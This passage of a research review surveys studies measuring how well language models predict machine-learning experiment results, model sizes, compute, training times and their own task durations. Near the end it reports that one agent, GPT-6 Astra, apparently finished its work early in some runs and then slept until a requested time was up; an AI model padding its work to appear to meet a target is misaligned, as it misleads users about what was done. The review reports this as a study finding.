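In the most direct check, Wan and Zhu kept the task description and the laboratory's files word for word but changed the hidden cause of the problem, and with it the results of new experiments. For instance, if a laboratory's low readings came from a faulty transfer of liquid, the altered version might have a different documented cause. A model that relied on memory would still give the published answer. Of the ten altered tasks that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the change in eight and followed only its direction in another. In the last, the conclusion was consistent with the change, but the agent hadn't verified it. This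 is good evidence that the agent was using its experiments, at least for conclusions about the cause of a problem.

A smaller test by Wan and Zhu shows how an agent might do when it can't run experiments. They asked DeepSeek-flash to play the laboratory and supply the readings for experiments with known results. Its answers deviated from the real record 41% of the time when it had only the task description, and 31% of its answers changed substantially when the researchers repeated the request in a new session. The deviations fell to 14% with the laboratory's raw files, and to 2% with the full system of files, tools and fitted programs. A stronger model might do better from the description alone, but no description contains the peculiarities of one laboratory's equipment.

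### Which route produced a given number?

Nobody can yet say with confidence which route the model took to a single estimate. It may well have combined routes, for example by recalling an accuracy and adjusting it by analogy. Asking the model is unreliable, as Opus 4.7's report that it knew 14 papers suggests. An explanation written after the number may be a reconstruction.

Researchers look for indirect signs of where a model's numbers come from, and these are ambiguous. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models predicted narrower ranges for algorithms' performance on well-known datasets (4.34 wide on average) than on newly generated ones (9.83), and treats this as a sign of memorisation. But the ranges for the smallest generated datasets averaged only 2.55, and no model could have memorised results for those datasets, so the difficulty of the problem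 seems to affect the width as well.

The source of the predictions is also unclear in *AssayBench* (2026), where Gemini 3 Pro predicted the results of biological screens more accurately when the screens were heavily cited. Its training data may have described those results, but heavily cited screens may also concern well-understood biology, where analogy works better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that study the inner workings of neural networks. Some of Claude Opus 4.1's outputs acknowledged familiarity with the published finding. Others showed no such familiarity but still included a guess close to the published mechanism.

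A more practical check, based on the changed-laboratory test, is to request the table of estimates again with one fact altered, such as half as many passes through the training data. If the estimate for ResNet-50 stays at exactly 76.13%, the model is probably repeating PyTorch's figure. If the estimate falls, it at least depends on the training recipe, though only real runs can show whether it falls by the right amount.

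## How accurate are predicted scores of machine-learning experiments?

Researchers have compared LLMs' predictions with the actual results of thousands of machine-learning experiments. Some asked the models which of several options would score highest, some asked whether a change would raise or lower a score, and some asked for the score itself.

For any given set of experiments, these questions get harder in that order. Suppose that three changes to a training recipe really alter its accuracy by +3, +1 and −1 points, and that two agents predict the effects. (The figures are made up.)

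| Change | Real effect | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +1.5 |
| B | +1 | +3 | +0.5 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |

The first agent is two points too optimistic about everything. It ranks the changes correctly, but it wrongly predicts that C will help. The second agent gets the ranking and all three directions right and still misses every value. In general, if an agent's predictions follow the line

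predicted change = a + b × real change

then the order is right whenever b is positive. The directions are reliably right only if a is zero as well, and the values are right only if a is zero and b is one. Real predictions also contain random error, which makes all three tasks harder. An agent that writes "78%" in a table of results has taken on the hardest of them.

Scores on different tasks aren't directly comparable. Random guessing gets 50% with two options and 33% with three. Numerical predictions have no such chance level, so researchers compare their error with that of a simple baseline, such as the average of all the results.

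### Choosing the better option

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. Models were given a description of each idea without its results and asked which one had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The test had 1,585 pairs, and at least one idea in each pair was published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

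GPT-4.1 picked the better of two ideas 51.9% of the time, even with a tool for searching earlier papers. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, it reached 77%. Random guessing on each question would have scored only 25%, because the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. They nevertheless describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1 may have had some real ability before fine-tuning, mixed with a bias towards whichever idea came first or second.

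Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing. On 45 pairs from their field, a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time and the fine-tuned system 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. The cleanest test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, so no model could have read the results. The system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve, so this result is encouraging but weak.

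Choosing between finished programs is closer to what an agent does when it selects a plan. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* tested this with 18,438 pairs of programs that agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of the pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Always picking the more complicated program was right in 50.8%. Accuracy rose from 56.7% with the code alone to 61.3% with a written report on the dataset.

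The same researchers then asked the models to rank whole lists of programs. The program ranked first was the best only 31.1% of the time, and the rank correlation was about 0.23, where 1 means two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. AutoML-Agent does this harder version of the task when it picks one plan out of several. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

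Newer models ranked experiments better in a study where the experiments were much larger. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,653 experiments on language models, which had taken about 172,000 hours of H100 processor time. They gave Claude Opus 5 the starting recipe and a proposed change, and asked it to predict the gain. Without records of earlier experiments, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains across five settings, from pretraining to the speed of a finished model. In a separate comparison of five pretraining settings, the average was 0.63, and individual settings ranged from 0.42 to 0.74. Records of earlier experiments raised both averages.

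### Ranking recipes that no model has seen

Ren, Guo and colleagues (*ArchitectureIQ*, 2026) generated 500 artificial datasets so that no model could remember the answers. They wrote three training recipes for each dataset and ran every recipe with ten random seeds. The networks were small and trained for at most 2,048 steps. The model under test saw the code for the data and the recipes, and had to pick the recipe with the best final score.

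GPT-5.6 Sol answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 5 answered 76.0%, against 33% for guessing. Ten human machine-learning researchers averaged 51% on a subset of 50 questions, and the best got 66%. These questions were more clear-cut than most real choices, because Ren and colleagues kept a question only if the winning recipe's worst run beat every rival's best run.

Accuracy depended heavily on what differed between the recipes. When only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training) differed, the leading models were right about 85% of the time. When only the architecture differed, Claude Opus 5 was right 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 58%, and GPT-6 Astra 38%, barely better than guessing. A fixed set of rules about effective learning rates answered 78.2% of the whole test correctly, although the researchers developed the rules on the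 same questions. Much of the models' skill may be knowing which optimizer will move the parameters furthest in a short training run.

In the table of three image classifiers, only the architecture changes, while the user's data and training recipe stay the same. An agent estimating the scores can draw on published ImageNet results for all three networks. But with an unfamiliar dataset, it would have to rely on its judgement of architectures, where these models were weakest.

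The models' answers also depended little on the dataset. Ren and colleagues built 52 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair offered the same three recipes but used different datasets, chosen so that a different recipe performed best on each. Four models got between 46% and 50% of these questions right, and changed their answer in only 6% to 23% of the pairs. A model that never changes its answer can be right about at most one question in each pair, so it can't score above 50%.

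Ren and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of options k grows, roughly as

accuracy = c + (1 − c)/k

The model scores as if it knew the answer to a share c of the questions and guessed the rest. For a model that gets 76% with three options, c is 0.64, so the formula gives 82% with two options and 68% with ten. The number of options alone can shift a score by several points, which is a reason not to compare the 76% here with the 61.5% for pairs of programs.

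### Will a change help or hurt?

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of both direction and size. It used eight tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle machine-learning competitions. The tasks included identifying who wrote horror stories, recognising dog breeds, flagging toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. For each task, the study started from a working program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard.

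A language model then proposed four changes to the program and implemented and ran each one. It proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs, for a total of 12 ideas. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for all eight tasks, giving 8 × 3 × 12 = 288 ideas. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 of them because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, and analysed the other 269.

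The models were asked for ideas, half to improve the score and half to worsen it, so that the outcomes would cover both directions. The harmful ideas had to be plausible proposals, without deliberate bugs or absurd settings. The models often misjudged their own ideas. When they were asked for an improvement, the score improved for 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas, 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Between 15% and 27% of the ideas meant to worsen the score improved it.

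Five models then predicted the outcome of every idea: the three that had proposed them, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3. Each prompt contained:

- the description of the competition and its data files
- the complete code of the current program, with its measured score
- the proposed change in words, and the exact lines of code that it altered
- the time limit, with runs stopped after 15 minutes

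The model had to give the new score. In one example, the current program for identifying authors had a log loss of 0.432. (Log loss penalizes giving a low probability to the right answer, so lower is better.) Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions, and the measured loss fell to 0.361.

Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so for 69%. Only about 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a lower score would have been right at most about 57% of the time. Many of the score changes were tiny, and their direction may depend on which examples were in the test data. All five models were more accurate when the researchers left out the smallest changes.

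### Predicting the size of the change

A change of 0.01 is large for some measures and trivial for others. To pool the eight tasks, Bansal and colleagues converted every change to a common scale:

normalised change = (new score − old score) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the real changes on that task. The researchers reversed the sign where lower scores are better, so a change of +1σ is an improvement about as large as the typical spread of outcomes on the task. They converted the predicted changes the same way, with the same σ.

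They then plotted each model's predictions against the real changes and drew the best-fitting straight line. R² measures how tightly the points follow that line, from 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (every point is on the line). The slope shows how much the prediction rises for each one-unit rise in the real change.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
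| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Kimi K3 gets the direction right nearly as often as GLM-5.3 and only somewhat less often than GPT-6 Astra, but its R² is a third of GPT-6 Astra's. Testing direction alone would have hidden much of the difference between the models.

An R² of 0.49 leaves large errors. Even after the best possible linear correction, the errors in Opus 5.5's predictions would have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49)σ, or about 0.71σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the actual changes. Predicting the average change every time would give errors of 1σ, so Opus 5.5's knowledge of machine learning, together with the code and the current score, reduces the typical error by a little under a third.

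The slopes are easy to misread. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, and for changes that turned out to be large, that is correct. A real improvement of 2σ went with a prediction of about 1.2σ from Opus 5.5 and 0.5σ from Kimi K3. But the user of an agent has the prediction and doesn't yet know the outcome, so the useful line is the one fitted the other way round, with real changes against predictions. Its slope equals R² divided by the first slope, which for Opus 5.5 is

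0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80

Each extra 1σ of predicted gain therefore came with only about 0.8σ of real gain on average, and 0.62σ for Kimi K3. Users who take the predictions at face value will tend to expect differences in gain that are too large.

Both statements can be true because of random error. The largest real changes include some that no model predicted, and some of the largest predictions were wrong. A forecaster whose predictions needed no correction, but whose R² was 0.49, would have a slope of 0.49 in the original plot. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model is too cautious.

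### Where the predictions were good and bad

Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a tabular-data task to 0.02 on leaf classification. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so one or two large changes can shift R² substantially. The best model did worst on the two image tasks, dog breeds and cleaning up scanned documents.

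The models predicted the effects of some ideas better than others. In a task to predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum had succeeded, Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column for the giver's name, if known, which presumably reveals much of the answer. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, but Kimi K3 had expected the score to fall. In a task to classify dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the classifier's parameters small, expecting this to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted −1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ. A model could judge the pizza column from its meaning, but the effect of the penalty depended on how a particular network behaved in training.

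More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. R² hardly changed for the other two. Ren and colleagues found no consistent gain from more reasoning on their questions about recipes, but they tested this with only 50 questions, too few to detect a gain of less than about seven points.

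The three strongest models did worse when the prompt left out the altered lines of code, and only Opus 5.5 did better when the prompt added a description of the data with its first 20 rows. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, but Opus 5.5 clearly did better with all of this information than with the idea alone.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether an idea's outcome depends on who writes the code, since predicting from the idea alone would then make little sense. They had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them, the two results differed by less than 0.25σ. They also found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas, with an average bias of 0.01σ relative to the other models' predictions for the same idea.

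### What the predictions are worth for choosing an experiment

An agent that can run only one experiment may only need the predictions to point to a good idea. According to Bansal and colleagues, the idea that a model ranks first achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. This fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 (R² = 0.49) and 36% for Kimi K3.

The rule follows from the correlation r between predictions and outcomes, assuming both are normally distributed. In this kind of plot, R² is the square of r. If a prediction lies z standard deviations (σ) above the average prediction, the outcome lies on average r × z standard deviations above the average outcome. Among ten candidates, the highest prediction and the highest outcome each lie about 1.54σ above their averages. The best idea therefore beats the average one by about 1.54σ, and the idea that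 Opus 5.5 picks beats it by about 0.7 × 1.54, or 1.08σ.

Most of the real outcomes in this study were close to zero and a few were very large, so they weren't normally distributed. If one candidate in ten is far better than the rest, the result depends mainly on whether the model picks that one, so the 70% is only a rough guide.

R² may also be lower in ordinary use. Half of the ideas were designed to hurt performance, which spread the outcomes out, and a wider spread tends to raise R² even if the prediction errors stay the same. An agent looking for improvements compares ideas that are all meant to help, so it has to make finer distinctions.

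The tasks were small, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge, and none involved training a language model. Wang and colleagues' experiments partly fill that gap. Without records of earlier experiments, Claude Opus 5's predictions differed from the measured gain by an average of 1.6 percentage points on teaching a small model mathematics, and by 6.0 points on improving a model's programming through reinforcement learning. Simple statistical methods that could use past experiments had smaller errors in both cases.

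### How much of the error is noise?

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they can't tell how much of the unexplained half was variation between seeds, which no model can predict.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this noise in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments within a fixed budget, which also includes a separate test of prediction. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 research attempts, some by people and some by models, on four tasks. The predictor received the task, the earlier experiments in the same attempt with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, and had to predict that experiment's score.

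To make the errors comparable, they divided each by how much the scores had been moving:

scaled error = |predicted score − real score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores

They capped each value at 2 so that a few large misses wouldn't dominate the average. Predicting the last score again gives an average of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. To estimate how much error is due to random variation, they ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new seeds. A predictor that knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211. This is a lower limit because it leaves out variation from different ways of coding the same experiment.

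Jaffe and Sherburn report that models have closed half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score (0.608) and the error of a perfect predictor (0.211), which puts the best model at roughly 0.41. If the scores in one attempt had been changing by two points at a time, repeating the last score would miss by about 1.2 points, a current model by 0.8, and a perfect predictor by 0.4. About half of the models' error is therefore due to noise, and a better predictor could avoid the rest. Progress has been slow, with the error falling by about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

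### Predicting without a measured score

The predictors in TasteVal and in Bansal and colleagues' test knew a measured score for a closely related program, which gave them a large advantage over an agent that has no results to start from. In the horror-story example, a model that expected no change would have answered 0.432, which is wrong by only 0.071. An agent without that score would have to estimate the starting point as well as the change, and it might not have any code to read. It also lacks the beginning of a training curve, which the forecasters in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had.

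In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what a program would print, including its score on held-out data, from its code and an overview of the dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 5% of the real score for 18.6% of the programs, and Qwen3-Coder-Next for 16.3%. Copying a typical score from past records of the same task, without using a model, came that close for 55.2%. Neither model is among the strongest, and some of their misses may come from wrongly predicting that a program would crash. Still, the gap suggests that knowing the usual range of scores on a task matters more than reading the program.

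In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 predict benchmark scores from descriptions alone. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on various benchmarks and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. For each score, they wrote a description of the task, data collection and testing method, leaving out the benchmark's name and any results.

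GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 for results from 2025. Predicting the overall average every time gives errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points, so GPT-5's errors were about a third smaller. Memory of published results can't explain much of this improvement, because the error was almost the same for 79 results that Park and colleagues collected as soon as the papers appeared. Seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points on 140 of the predictions, only slightly better than the 21.7 from predicting the average.

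GPT-5 was better at ranking related tests. When two tests differed only in which part of a benchmark they used, it picked the one with the higher score well over half the time, and more often when the real gap was wide. Qwen3-32B's average error was only four or five points larger than GPT-5's, but its accuracy on these pairs was nearly 20 percentage points lower. A predictor's average error is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks tests.

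Park and colleagues sorted the 100 largest errors by cause. In 34 of them, GPT-5 had stayed too close to the score expected from random guessing. In 32, it had underestimated how mistakes add up in multi-step tasks. GPT-5 tended to be more accurate when it stated higher confidence. On the newly published results, its average error with web search was 14.1 points overall and 9.3 points for the 23 predictions in which it was more than 50% confident.

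An error of 15 points would be implausible for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where published accuracies under different training recipes lie within about five or six points of each other. An agent that knows those figures is very unlikely to be off by more than a few points if the recipe is sensible. The user's own dataset has no published scores, so the agent's situation is much closer to that of GPT-5 predicting from anonymous descriptions.

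## How accurate are estimates of model size, compute and training time?

The table of image classifiers also has columns for parameters and training time. An agent can calculate the parameter count exactly, but training time also depends on the speed of the machine.

### Working out a parameter count

A short formula gives almost exactly the size of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For example, a network built like the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has L = 12 layers and a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens, which are short pieces of text. Its width is d = 768, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 768 numbers.

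Each layer has two main parts. The attention part, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part expands each token's list of d numbers to 4d and shrinks it back to d, which takes another 8d² parameters. The L layers together have 12·L·d² parameters, a special case of the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The network also stores embeddings, one list of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary and one for each of the 1,024 positions in its input.

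| Part | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12·L·d² | 84,934,656 |
| Token embeddings | V·d | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024·d | 786,432 |
| Biases and normalisation | 13·L·d + 2d | 121,344 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

The first three rows add up to about 124.3 million. The rest are biases, which are offsets added after each matrix multiplication (9d per layer), and the parameters of normalisation, which rescales the numbers between steps (4d per layer, plus 2d at the end). These bring the total to 124.4 million.

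An agent that forgets the remainder is off by only 0.1%, but one that uses the formula for a different design can be much further off. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about how models improve with size, gives a formula for another kind of transformer. With GPT-2's depth, width and vocabulary, that formula gives 162.1 million parameters, 30% more than GPT-2 has. The layers are almost exactly the same size in both designs, but the other design has separate vocabulary matrices for input and output, while GPT-2 uses one for both.

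People also disagree about which parameters to count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves out the embeddings, which would give this network 85 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. Both 85 million and 124 million can therefore be correct for the same network, so a table should state which count it uses.

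There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests how often language models get parameter counts right.

### From operations to hours

The amount of arithmetic in training also has a simple formula. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the network takes 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6·N·D operations, and

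training time = 6·N·D / (rated speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because the chip spends time waiting for data, moving numbers in and out of memory, and doing small operations that don't use its full capacity.

Suppose the user trains the GPT-2-style network on 10 billion tokens, using one chip rated at 10^15 operations per second. The estimated compute is 6 × 124.4 million × 10 billion, or about 7.5 × 10^18 operations.

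| Utilisation | Training time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 hours |
| 40% | 5.2 hours |
| 20% | 10.4 hours |

The formula leaves out the part of the attention arithmetic that grows with the length of text the network processes at once. Including it would add about 8% here, far less than the doubling between the last two rows, so the answer depends mainly on utilisation, which nobody has measured.

An agent that assumed 40% utilisation would have predicted 26 hours for a ResNet-50 recipe that took 110 hours on four V100 processors. The rule of six operations per parameter doesn't work for this kind of network, because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many places in the image. One image takes about 4.1 billion multiplications and as many additions, and training triples that, so 600 passes through 1.28 million images take about 1.9 × 10^19 operations. Nvidia rates the V100 at up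 to 125 trillion operations per second, so four of them at full speed would finish in ten and a half hours. The real run achieved only about a tenth of that speed.

*How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful formula on single passes through networks that process text or images. The formula takes the longer of two times: the time to do the arithmetic at the chip's rated speed and the time to move the data at the rated memory speed. On 42 runs, its estimates were on average 56% too low. The researchers then used 106 measured runs to learn a correction, which cut the formula's average error from 22.8 to 2.75 milliseconds. A statistical model that predicted the time directly from the same information had an average error of 11.9 milliseconds, so the formula was useful when corrected with real runs.

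### Asking a language model how long training will take

The same study tested language models' estimates of training time directly. Molakalapalli and colleagues collected 801 training runs from a university cluster, each on a single graphics processor. The networks included text classifiers, small language models and image classifiers. For each test run, a language model received the settings a user would know beforehand, such as the network, the batch size, the number of passes through the training data and the type of processor. It had to reply with a single number in a fixed format, without using tools.

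In 586 of the runs, the researchers' own scripts timed the training loop. In the other 215, the time came from Trainer, a widely used training program from Hugging Face. The table gives results for the runs set aside for testing, 121 from the first group and 45 from the second. The error is the average percentage by which an estimate missed the real time, and "within 2×" means between half and twice the real time.

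| Predictor | Error, own scripts | Within 2× | Error, Trainer | Within 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 93% | 41% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with five examples | 39% | 92% | 20% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 238% | 30% | 69% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 505% | 31% | 39% | 62% |
| Linear regression on past runs | 31% | 92% | 28% | 98% |
| Median of past runs | 150% | 43% | 51% | 80% |

Opus 5.5 was given no measured runs from this cluster, yet it did about as well on the scripted runs as a regression fitted to 465 of them. Its estimates must have relied on fairly accurate information about how fast such training usually runs. The two smaller, open-weight models did worse on these runs than a predictor that gives the same answer every time. An agent's estimate of training time may therefore be useful or worthless, depending on the model.

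Showing Opus 5.5 five measured examples halved its error on the Trainer runs but made its estimates for the scripted runs worse. With the examples, it gave higher estimates for 97 of the 121 scripted runs, and the researchers couldn't establish why. Perhaps the examples happened to be slow runs.

These results probably overstate how accurate the predictors would be on a user's job. Most of the runs apparently took minutes rather than hours, and they used familiar networks. The researchers also excluded some runs because of how they turned out, including, in an earlier version of the collection, 185 runs in which loading the data took up too much of the time. Slow loading can make a job take far longer than its settings suggest, and a user's job may well have this problem.

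Accuracy also depends on which part of the run is timed. Asked how long a trained language model takes to generate text, Qwen3.5-9B gave estimates that were 99% too low on average, and GPT-OSS-120B's were 90% too low. In one measured configuration, generating up to 64 tokens took 1,212 milliseconds, so an estimate 99% too low would be about 12 milliseconds. Opus 5.5 was off by 19% on this test. But when the timing covered only the time spent inside a certain type of translation and summarisation network, Opus 5.5's estimates were 67% too low, and only 22% were within a factor of two.

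### Counting operations from code

The formula 6·N·D works for standard transformers, but for other programs an agent has to read the code and count the operations. *Counting Without Running* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 577 kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The models received each kernel's source code, inputs and launch settings, and had to estimate how many single-precision (32-bit) and double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic operations it would perform. The researchers compared these estimates with counts from Nvidia's profiler, which records what the processor does.

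In 204 of the kernels, the source code alone determines the count. GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, had almost no error on these. The other 373 contain operations that don't appear in the source code. On Nvidia's hardware, for example, a division in double precision also triggers some single-precision operations. The models usually gave a single-precision count of zero in these cases.

For kernels that used both precisions, the reasoning models' single-precision counts were off by an average factor of about 10^6.5, or three million. That figure sounds worse than it is. The researchers measured the error as

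|log₁₀(predicted + 1) − log₁₀(real + 1)|

so a model that answers 0 when the real count is three million gets an error of 6.5, even if the kernel performs billions of other operations. For estimating running time, such a miss may hardly matter. It does mean that a confident count can leave out a whole category of work.

A year later, largely the same team tested newer models on a harder problem. In *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate both the number of operations a kernel performs and the amount of data it moves to and from memory. The ratio of the two helps show whether arithmetic or memory limits the kernel's speed. The 179 cases covered five families of kernels on four processors, with several programming systems and modified versions of the code. Three models answered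 each case five times.

GPT-5.6 Sol's operation counts were within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones in 16% of its answers when it had only the source code. This rose to 88% when it also received the compiler's output, which lists the instructions that the processor will carry out. The other two models also counted much better with this output. An agent can get the output without running the kernel or having access to the processor.

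Memory traffic remained hard to estimate even with the compiler's output, and only 36% to 40% of estimates were within a factor of 1.2. This is because traffic depends on how much data the processor can reuse from its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The same kernel code moved 290 megabytes on an A10 processor but only about 150 on an A100 or H100. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were close for the A100 and H100 but a third too low for the A10. For another kernel, which reads its data in widely spaced steps, it never got the ratio right on any processor.

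The researchers also let the models work as agents in a sandbox, where they could compile code and write their own analysis programs but had no graphics processor. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote a program to simulate the cache. The share of its ratios within a factor of 1.2 rose from 32% to 39%, at 3.6 times the cost. The other two models did not clearly improve and often failed to finish.

The models' rough judgements were much more reliable than their numerical estimates. When the models had the compiler's output, their estimates correctly implied whether arithmetic or memory was the bottleneck in 78% to 92% of answers. Always choosing the more common bottleneck for each processor and precision would have been right 73% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Predict Parallel Code Performance?* (2025), an earlier study of the same question, reported a best accuracy of 64%, though on different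 programs.

### Memory and program speed

A training job that needs more memory than the processor has will crash, so users want to know the requirement in advance. Part of it is easy to calculate. With a common training method (Adam, in 32-bit precision), each parameter needs 4 bytes for its value, 4 for the direction of its next adjustment and 8 for a running record of past adjustments. The GPT-2-style network therefore needs 16 × 124.4 million bytes, or about 2 gigabytes. The network's intermediate results also take up memory, and the amount grows with the number of examples it processes at once.

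Adding up these amounts still doesn't give the job's total memory use. *Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis* (2025) calls the belief that it does a frequent misunderstanding, because the software that allocates the memory has its own behaviour. The tool in that study monitors the job on a CPU and infers how much GPU memory it will need. Other researchers apply equations to each layer, as in *GPU Memory Prediction for Multimodal Model Training* (2025), or train small neural networks to sort jobs into memory ranges, as in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (2026). None of these tools uses a general-purpose language model to make the estimate, so they don't show how far to trust an agent's unaided estimates.

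The closest evidence comes from a language model trained specifically to make such predictions. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model to predict a program's memory use from its code. Its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the real values on solutions to programming competitions, and an average rank correlation above 0.5 across 24 programming languages in another collection. The same kind of model can also predict how fast kernels and neural networks run. But these results only show how well the predictions are ordered, and a user who needs to know whether a job fits into 24 gigabytes of memory needs an accurate value.

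Language models have the same difficulty with the speed of ordinary programs. In *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026), a language model had to predict a program's running times on eight and sixteen threads (parts of the work that run at the same time), given the main part of the program and its times on one, two and four threads. The model struggled to predict accurate times for all but two of the programs, although it could often predict the trend. For one program, the model saw only a seven-line loop, but most of the running time went on other parts of the program and on writing the output. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) requires less precision, because the model assigns probabilities to eight ranges of speed-up.

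### An agent's own running time

The time an agent takes to finish a task is different from the time a model takes to train. The agent's time includes writing text, calling tools and deciding what to do next, and it may not include any training. Evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other, but users ask for estimates of both, and plans list both in minutes.

In an early test, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked models to estimate how long they would need for 68 tasks. Their estimates were four to seven times too long. The models predicted minutes, which a person might need, for tasks they finished in seconds.

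*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer agents, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to programming and research. Each agent ran in its developer's own coding software. The researchers asked the agent how many minutes a task would take, then gave it the same task in a new session with no time limit. They measured error as a factor, so estimates of 5 and 20 minutes for a 10-minute task are both wrong by a factor of 2.

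| Agent | Median estimate | Median real time | Typical error | Estimates too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times | 83% |

Sol's estimates were about three times too long on average, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Fable's were only 1.3 times too long on average, and most of its error was scatter, which dividing by a constant would not remove.

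Estimates can also be accurate on average by coincidence. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted roughly an hour and a half for most of a set of programming tasks, regardless of how long the tasks actually took. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because it predicted 99 minutes on average and needed 85. GPT-5.5 made similar predictions but needed only 17.5 minutes on average.

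In another experiment, the researchers told the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let them check a clock. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Astra's typical error was a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 when it had to predict how long a task would take. Sol's was 1.77, compared with 3.8 for its predictions. Fable did no better with a set time, with a typical error of 2.86 compared with 2.6 for its predictions. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish its work and then sleep until the time was up.

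### What the agents knew about elapsed time

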